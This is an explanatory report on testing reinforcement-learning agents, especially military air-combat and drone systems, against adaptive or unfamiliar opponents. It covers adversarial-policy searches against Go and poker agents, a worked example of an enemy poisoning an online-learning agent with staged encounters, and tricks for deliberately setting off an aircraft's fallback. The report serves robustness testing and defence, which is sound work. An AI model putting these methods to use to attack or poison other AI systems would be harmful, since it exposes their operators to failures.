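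The team should set the search budget as a share of the compute used to train the policy. Successful attacks on Go programs used from 0.13% to 26%, so a search that stops at 1% would have missed most of them. The budget should also cover several attackers with different starting points. The gift attack came from an attacker that started from an early version of the cyclic attacker, saved before the cyclic attacker had settled on rings.

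Testers also need to fix the stopping rule in advance. For example, the search could end when an attacker causes failures in more than half of 400 fresh trials, or when the budget runs out. The trials must be fresh because using the same trials to choose the best of many attackers and to measure its success exaggerates that success. It is not a good reason to stop if one attacker's progress levels off. In the nine-round experiment, the fifth, sixth and eighth attackers did poorly against the defenders they were supposed to beat. Those defenders looked robust, but the ninth attacker later beat all of them.

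If the search finds an attack, the team can retrain the policy. It should keep some attackers out of the retraining and run a new search afterward, because testing only against the old attacks would not show whether the policy can handle new ones.

A failed search needs careful wording because the result applies only to the attacker tested. If an attacker wins none of 1,000 games, its true success rate is below about 0.3%, with 95% confidence. The patched KataGo won all 1,000 games against the passing attack but lost every game to the next attacker.

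The team can measure how good its search is by running it on policies with known weaknesses. Timbers and colleagues did this in poker, using deliberately bad players whose exploitability they could calculate. Their learned attacker found 98.9% of the possible gain against a player that acted at random, but only 69% against one that always called. An older method built on poker knowledge found 64.6% against the random player and 99.1% against the one that always called, so using both methods would have found nearly all of the possible gain against each player. A driving team could plant a fault, such as treating every slow car as a fixed object, and check whether the search finds it. If the search misses the planted fault, its failure to find anything in the real policy is very weak evidence that the policy is sound. If it finds the planted fault but nothing in the real policy, the team can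 report that attackers with the stated access and budget found no failure, though a different method or a larger budget might still find one.

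## Preparing a military system for an adversary trained differently

The attackers in the Go and humanoid experiments could play against a frozen copy of their victim as often as they liked. An enemy air force can't do that unless it captures or steals a copy. But the side that fields the system has a similar problem, because it must train and test against an opponent it has hardly seen. A robotaxi company can spend months recording drivers in Pittsburgh, but nobody has recordings of how another country's pilots will fly in a future war.

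What an air force observes of a rival in peacetime may mislead it. Unlike ordinary drivers, who don't hide how they merge, the rival has good reason to keep its best tactics out of exercises that foreign radar can track, and it might even rehearse false ones there. Once fighting starts, the rival also drops any tactic that stops working.

Developers often train military systems against opponents they create themselves, which tend to fly and fight like the developers' own side. According to DARPA's page on its *Constructive Machine Learning Battles with Adversary Tactics* (COMBAT) programme, the people who play the enemy in US Army wargames rely on long-established techniques and procedures. A system trained against such opponents may learn mainly how to beat its own side's idea of the enemy. Most of the public evidence on this problem comes from air combat, because DARPA held an open competition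 in it and researchers can study it in simulators and with small drones.

### The AlphaDogfight Trials

DARPA held the AlphaDogfight Trials in 2019 and 2020 to find out whether software could learn close-range air combat. *AlphaDogfight Trials* (DeMay, White and colleagues, 2022) describes the competition from the perspective of its organisers at the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory. Eight teams, from small companies to Lockheed Martin, built agents to fly a simulated F-16 in one-on-one fights.

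The laboratory supplied practice opponents of increasing difficulty. "Zombie" flew straight and level, and "Rosie" made small changes of height and speed at set times. A scripted agent, meant to simulate a novice pilot, recognised the state of the fight and chose a prepared response. The most advanced, AlphaMav0, was meant to simulate an expert and learned by self-play against earlier versions of itself. The simpler reactive agents followed rules based on basic fighter manoeuvres, the standard moves that pilots learn, so they shared some of the human pilots' doctrine.

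Teams received these opponents before the first event and could train against them as the laboratory updated them, so the first two events tested the agents against familiar kinds of opponents. From May 2020 the teams' agents also fought one another. This was a better test of how they handled unfamiliar behaviour, although every team had developed its agent in the same simulator for the same contest.

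An agent from a small company, Heron Systems, beat Lockheed Martin's agent 16 kills to 4 in the final. It then won all five fights against an F-16 pilot with the call sign Banger, a graduate of the Air Force's weapons instructor course. The Center for Public Integrity's *Machine beats man in air combat simulations* adds that Heron's agent had 213 kills and 16 losses against other programs, and that Banger never fired a shot.

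The simulation made the task easier. The agent had perfect information about both aircraft, as DeMay and colleagues acknowledge, so it never had to find its opponent with radar or a camera. C4ISRNET's *AI algorithm defeats human fighter pilot in simulated dogfight* (2020) calls the conditions unrealistic. Banger flew in a virtual-reality headset, and each fight started from a neutral position. Colonel Daniel Javorsek, who ran the programme for DARPA, told Fortune (2020) that the results came with "plenty of caveats and disclaimers".

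Heron's agent won mostly by flying almost straight at its opponent and firing accurately as the two aircraft met. Human pilots who were watching pointed out that this would break the safety rules of a real training fight, according to Sandboxx's *AI wins flawless victory against human fighter pilot in DARPA dogfight*. Banger had presumably learned among pilots who followed those rules, so he was the one facing an adversary trained differently. He had watched the earlier contests and tried to adapt. In the fifth fight, he turned hard away to gain distance and lasted longer, but he still lost.

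Five fights are also a small sample. If they were independent, five wins out of five would show with 95% confidence only that the agent beats this pilot under these conditions more than 55% of the time. They weren't quite independent, since Banger was learning as he went. The result is even weaker evidence of how the agent would do against a pilot who has had a month to study it.

### From simulation to real aircraft

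The trials led into DARPA's Air Combat Evolution programme. When DARPA announced it in 2019, the plan was to move from simulation to small aircraft and then to full-size ones. The fights would become harder only after human pilots trusted the software to show "bounded, transparent and predictable" behaviour. Predictable behaviour makes sense for safety, but an enemy can exploit it, so a finished system would need to be predictable to its own side while being much harder for the enemy to predict.

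The programme's main aircraft is the X-62A, a heavily modified two-seat F-16 that carries safety pilots. InternetUA's *Американський винищувач із ШІ готують до нових випробувань* (2026) recounts that in 2023 its software flew practice dogfights against a human-piloted F-16. DARPA announced those fights in 2024 without saying who won. Copp's *AI-controlled fighter jet takes Air Force secretary on historic ride* (2024) reports that Air Force Secretary Frank Kendall rode in the aircraft in May 2024 while the software flew it at more than 550 miles an hour, chasing a crewed jet.

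Tests in 2026 removed one of AlphaDogfight's simplifications by making the software use a real sensor. *X-62 VISTA Conducts AI-Controlled Intercepts with IRST Pod* (D'Urso, 2026) reports that the X-62A carried out 27 autonomous intercepts in eight flights using an infrared pod. The target was a T-38 training jet (Ryan, 2026, *AI Flies X-62 VISTA Live-Target Intercepts*). These flights are good evidence that the software can find and reach another aircraft, but little evidence of how it would perform against a pilot with unfamiliar tactics.

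The work has since spread to ordinary F-16s. DARPA (2026) reported in July that a software agent was flying one of several F-16s converted under the VENOM programme, with a person supervising. By September, according to Aviation Week's *DARPA Prepares To Tackle Next CCA Autonomy Challenge*, such systems routinely flew mock dogfights within visual range, and the next step was combat beyond visual range. The X-62A is getting a better radar. The Air Force wanted three research proposals for its flights in fiscal years 2027 and 2028 and received more than 30.

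The AlphaDogfight scores are public, and the final is on YouTube. But claims about how well the X-62A and the VENOM aircraft fight are based on officials' statements. DARPA and the Air Force have released counts of flights and intercepts, but they do not appear to have published win rates, descriptions of the opponents' tactics, or comparisons of performance against familiar and unfamiliar opponents.

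### What agents lose against unfamiliar opponents

In *Learned Controllers for Agile Quadrotors in Pursuit-Evasion Games*, Sánchez Roncero, Cai and colleagues (2025) trained one small drone to catch another and the other to escape. They compared three ways of choosing training opponents over 13 rounds of training, then tested each method's final pursuer and evader against those from the other two.

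The score in the table is the lower of a method's success rates in the two roles, averaged over three training runs. The last column uses 60 different starting arrangements.

| Training opponents | Usual starting positions | Varied starting positions |
|---|---|---|
| Latest opponent only | 0.27 | 0.15 |
| All earlier opponents, equally often | 0.40 | 0.19 |
| All earlier opponents, difficult ones more often | 0.59 | 0.44 |

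Training against a pool of opponents raised the score, and favouring the difficult ones more than doubled it. But even that method failed in about 40% of contests in its weaker role. The test opponents also closely resembled the training opponents, with the same simulator, rewards and type of network. An enemy's drones would share any of these only by chance.

In simulation, the best method also had trouble with a very easy target, catching a hovering drone less often than the method that sampled opponents equally. The software had given hovering, circling and figure-eight targets a single difficulty score, so success against the moving targets reduced practice against the hovering one. Scoring hovering separately fixed the problem. Even so, an enemy may succeed with tactics no better than those of the training opponents if the system has practised too little against them.

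A change in the opponent can also undo a pursuer's success during training. In *Agile Interception of a Flying Target using Competitive Reinforcement Learning*, Gavin, Lacroix and Bronz (2026) trained a net-carrying interceptor that at first overfitted to a predictable evader. When the evader learned to dodge, the interceptor could no longer catch it until the interceptor found a new strategy, and this cycle repeated several times. In a follow-up, *Intercepting an Agile Target with Net-Carrying Drones using Competitive Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the drones train against a pool of past opponents and face the harder ones more often.

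Training can also make an agent worse against opponents it used to handle. In *AgilePE*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a pursuer to keep an evader within its field of view, with both sides learning at once. They tested later pursuers against an evader saved early in training. As training continued, the share of time the pursuer kept that evader in view fell from 73% to 54% in one run and from 71% to 43% in another. Against their current training partners, the same pursuers reached 91% and 79%, so a team that watched only those figures would have missed the decline.

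The same thing can happen in much simpler settings. In a non-military game described in *Territory Paint Wars* (2026), an agent's win rate against a random opponent fell from 73.5% to 21.6% with further training. Its win rate against its training partner stayed near 50% because the two were adapting to each other.

The two drone studies reached different conclusions about the remedy. Tang and colleagues found that, for the same amount of training, plain self-play had the best average results against a range of learned opponents, while Sánchez Roncero and colleagues found that training only against the latest opponent was the worst option. This may be because both sides learned simultaneously in Tang and colleagues' self-play, whereas in the other study one side stayed frozen while the other trained. The studies also measured success differently, and Tang and colleagues compared only two training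 runs per method. A team would therefore need to test whether a pool of past opponents helps its own system.

Studies of full-size air combat test systems less strictly against unfamiliar opponents. In *Evolutionary Enhanced Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Air Combat*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) simulated fights between pairs of aircraft beyond visual range. One version of their system, trained against opponents of fixed difficulty, had a high win rate, which they attribute mainly to overfitting. To show that their full method generalises, they ran 1,000 fights against each of several rival algorithms. But those rivals had trained against the same opponents as the full method, from a pool that started with a single rule-based program written in the researchers' laboratory.

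Other recent studies have similar limits, and none of them measures how much worse a fighter agent performs against an opponent built by other people under another doctrine. In *Coordinated Strategies in Realistic Air Combat by Hierarchical Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025), all the opponents in the later stages of training came from the system's own earlier policies. Sun and Tan (2026), in *BVR Sim*, trained a policy on the F-16 and report an average win rate of 45.5% when it flew four other types of aircraft. That result measures the effect of changing the agent's own aircraft, not its enemy. *Integrating Simulation and Machine Learning for Autonomous Aerial Combat Agents* (2026), a thesis summary from November, leaves self-play against adaptive opponents to future work.

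### Changed tactics, jamming and changed appearance

In a war, an autonomous system can start failing for several reasons at once. Jamming blocks or falsifies the signals it receives. Camouflage and decoys change what its sensors detect, so it may misidentify objects. When the enemy changes tactics, the system may detect and identify everything correctly but still mispredict what the enemy will do next. More training images would help with camouflage but not with a new tactic.

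Ukraine's use of the Patriot air-defence system is a documented case of an adversary changing its behaviour. Patriot's software tracks an incoming missile, predicts its path and can launch interceptors automatically. An ordinary ballistic missile follows a predictable arc. In August 2025 the US Special Inspector General for Operation Atlantic Resolve, citing the Defense Intelligence Agency, reported that Ukraine was struggling to use Patriot consistently because Russian missiles could now change trajectory in flight. In October the Financial Times reported that Ukraine's interception rate for ballistic missiles had fallen from 37% in August to 6% in September.

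The interception figures come from Ukrainian military data, and the explanation comes from officials. The share of missiles intercepted depends on how many interceptors Ukraine had and whether the missiles were aimed at places that Patriot covered, so the new manoeuvres may not explain the whole fall. Russia modified the missiles as well as the way it used them. Patriot is a largely engineered system, so the case resembles the MIT car's 3 m/s threshold more than a failure of machine learning. In both cases, the software relied on an assumption about how others move, and the assumption stopped being true.

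### Stating what the system assumes about the enemy

As with a car, preparation can start with a list of assumptions about how others will behave. A dogfighting agent might depend on an enemy who avoids head-on passes, wants to survive, and won't sacrifice one aircraft to set up a shot for another.

The entries will come from intelligence reports, the habits of the developers' own pilots or the simulator's default settings, and most will not be based on measurements. A range reflects this uncertainty better than a single number, and the team can test both ends of it. The team should also date each entry, because an observation from an exercise five years ago may describe tactics the enemy has since dropped.

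The main US policy on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon revised in January 2023. It requires such weapons to work as expected in realistic conditions against adversaries who adapt and take practicable countermeasures. That is the right standard, but the directive doesn't require developers to list their assumptions about those adversaries, so a reviewer may be unable to tell which countermeasures the developers left out.

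In *The Status of Test, Evaluation, Verification, and Validation (TEV&V) of Autonomous Systems*, a 2018 study for the Pentagon from the Institute for Defense Analyses, Haugh, Sparrow and Tate say that training data must represent the range of inputs a system will meet in operation. Before a war, nobody can check whether data about an enemy meet that condition.

### Building opposing forces that fight differently

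DARPA's COMBAT programme aimed to develop software that would control an enemy brigade in Army simulations, adapt to what US forces did, and explore how an adversary's tactics might evolve. DARPA hoped the software would react in ways that human role-players could not easily reproduce. The Pentagon's operational test office (DOT&E) listed the programme in *COMBAT* (2023). DARPA now describes the programme as complete, but its page gives no results, so outsiders can't judge whether the simulated brigades behaved like a foreign army or like a more inventive American one.

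An earlier DARPA programme, Gamebreaker, looked for weaknesses more aggressively. Breaking Defense's *DARPA Wants Wargame AI To Never Fight Fair* (2020) reported that Northrop Grumman was building software to find strategies that defeat opponents in a wargame.

An adaptive opponent isn't automatically a foreign one. If it has the same goals as the system it fights, it may never try something that an enemy with other priorities would do routinely. Suppose a head-on attack has a 50% chance of destroying the other aircraft and a 60% chance of losing one's own. If both aircraft are worth 1 point, the attack is worth $0.5-0.6=-0.1$, and a trained opponent learns to avoid it. An enemy with cheap uncrewed aircraft might value its own at 0.5. The attack is then worth $0.5-0.3=0.2$, and that enemy would use it constantly. (These numbers are invented.)

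A team can therefore get real variety by changing what its simulated enemies value, which weapons they save, which safety rules they ignore and how much freedom their commanders give them. People who have studied the foreign force should choose these settings. Sun and Tan's simulator already includes scripted opponents with aggressive, standoff and mutual-assured-destruction styles, which are a reasonable start. The team should also include crude opponents, since even the best pursuer drones had trouble with a hovering target.

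*Trustworthy Autonomy* (Porter, McAnally and colleagues, 2020), another Institute for Defense Analyses report, recommends environments for testing different autonomous systems and people together, in simulation and live. This would expose a system to more kinds of behaviour. But a simulated enemy can be varied, skilful and adaptive and still differ from the real one, and no test before a war can determine by how much.

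### Testing on opponents kept back from training

A military team has to keep some opponents out of training altogether so that it can test the system against them. *Beyond Static Evaluation* (2026) used language models to develop strategies for an adversarial game against five opponents, then tested the strategies against those five and another five not used in development. A military team could copy this design. The gap between the two results estimates how much worse the system performs against unfamiliar opponents.

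The withheld opponents should come from a separate team, preferably one that uses a different training method and works from a different doctrine. Otherwise the test will have the same weakness as the air-combat studies, where rival programs trained against the same opponents.

The number of opponents matters more than the number of fights. Ten thousand fights against one opponent measure performance precisely, but only against that opponent. If a system beats all five withheld opponents, as many as 45% of the other opponents the same team might have built could still beat it, at 95% confidence. To bring that figure below 10%, the system would have to beat all of 29 withheld opponents. Even then, the result covers only the kinds of opponent the testing team can imagine. The team should report the worst result as well as the average, because an enemy who discovers the worst case will keep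 using it.

Haugh and colleagues expect adversarial testing to be especially important in defence, because rare but catastrophic failures are harder to avoid there than in commercial settings. Porter and colleagues advise testers to measure a system's flexibility as well as its performance, because developers can raise a score by over-optimising for one task. Directive 3000.09 requires realistic operational testing. None of this guidance sets a minimum number of withheld opponents or limits how far performance may drop, so a programme could satisfy it by testing against a few opponents from its own laboratory.

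### Deciding when to hand control back

A person can take over only if there is time. The rules for automated lane keeping normally give a driver ten seconds. If two fighters fly towards each other at 250 m/s each, the gap between them shrinks by 5 km in that time, which is much of the distance at which a close-range fight takes place. Once a dogfight has begun, a supervisor who has to work out the situation from a screen is unlikely to be able to step in soon enough to help.

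For close combat, commanders therefore need to decide beforehand under what conditions the aircraft may enter a fight, and the aircraft needs a fallback it can carry out alone, such as breaking off. Combat at longer range leaves somewhat more time. In one simulated shot that Sun and Tan describe, a missile took 28 or 36 seconds, depending on its guidance method, to hit a target that was 16 nautical miles away at launch.

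The team also has to choose what triggers the fallback. One option is to count how often the enemy does something the system had given a low probability, as in the earlier example of left-turning drivers. A commander could require the aircraft, after two such actions, to leave or to stop relying on its forecasts and keep a larger distance.

An enemy who learns about the trigger can set it off on purpose. Haugh and colleagues give the example of an attacker who repeatedly activates an uncrewed aircraft's collision avoidance by creating illusions of nearby objects. Similarly, a few strange manoeuvres could drive off every aircraft designed to withdraw when an opponent behaves unexpectedly. Testers should therefore reward the opponents they use for causing false alarms as well as for winning.

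Directive 3000.09 requires a weapon to complete an engagement within the time and area that its commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or ask an operator for further input. Time and area are easy to measure, but the directive sets no comparable limit on how unfamiliar an enemy's behaviour may become before the weapon must stop.

Porter and colleagues propose introducing risky systems in stages, as hospitals do with junior doctors. The military would first field the least dangerous function under supervision, while the system recorded what it would have done with the more dangerous ones. The military would give the system more freedom as those decisions proved sound. This is a sensible way to limit harm, but, as in any open-loop test, the enemy never responds to the recorded decisions.

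### Updating a system during a war

Once the enemy's real tactics appear, the force finally has the data it lacked. People disagree about how quickly it should use them.

Porter and colleagues describe exploitation as a continuing contest and advise testers to compare how fast an adversary can find new weaknesses with how fast their own side can fix them. They expect that a faster cycle will probably be critical to fielding these systems at all. They also want systems to record their own data in exercises and operations so that developers can learn about weaknesses and fix them.

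Suppose the enemy needs 60 days after each fix to find another tactic that works, and the force then needs 10 days to collect examples and retrain, and 20 days to test. The system is vulnerable for 30 of every 90 days, or 33% of the time. If testing takes only five days, the figure falls to 20%, and with no testing it falls to 14%.

Haugh and colleagues warn that a system that keeps learning in use may no longer behave as it did when testers approved it, so it needs regular regression tests, which check that old abilities still work. Testers also need to predict, to some extent, how further learning will change the system, which Haugh and colleagues describe as a new challenge. The 2023 directive likewise requires new testing when machine learning changes how a weapon operates.

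These dangers can cancel the benefit of speed. In the example, suppose that one in ten untested updates contains a fault as harmful as the enemy's tactic, that the fault lasts until the next update, and that five days of testing would have caught it. Without testing, the system would be vulnerable about 23% of the time, compared with 20% with a short test. The best choice depends on the fault rate, which a force can estimate only if it keeps testing at least some of its updates.

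The enemy can also supply misleading data. *Adversarial Online Learning*, a technical report in the US military's archive, describes a project to demonstrate the security weaknesses of algorithms that learn while in use. Suppose an agent initially estimates a 50% chance that enemy fighters will turn away when it challenges them, and weights that estimate as if it came from ten encounters. The enemy then stages 40 encounters in which its pilots always turn away. The agent's estimate rises to $(5+40)/(10+40)=90\%$, and the enemy then launches an attack in which no pilots turn away.

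The force could limit the combined weight of all field data to that of ten encounters, which would hold the estimate at 75%. But this would also make the system slower to adapt when the enemy's behaviour really had changed. Human analysts can help by checking whether the data come from encounters in which the enemy had something to lose, since the enemy risks more by using deception there.

A compromise is to prepare several policies before the war, test them all, and let the system or its commander switch between them. Switching is fast and uses only tested behaviour, but the system has to recognise which enemy it faces. *Automated Cyber Defense with Generalizable Graph-based Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) describes a network-defence agent that chose between expert policies for two kinds of scripted attacker. When one of the attackers slowed down, the agent chose the policy for the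 other and did badly. In the same study, a single policy trained against both attackers did slightly better against one of them than a policy trained only against that attacker.

The speed of an update can also depend on how much it changes. If analysts only adjust a number within a range testers have already covered, such as how often the enemy attacks head-on, a short check may be enough. If they retrain the network, testers need to run it against the withheld opponents again, and against simulated versions of every tactic the enemy has used. The older tactics matter because further training made Tang and colleagues' pursuers worse against an earlier evader. An enemy who notices such a lapse can go back to a tactic the previous version could beat.
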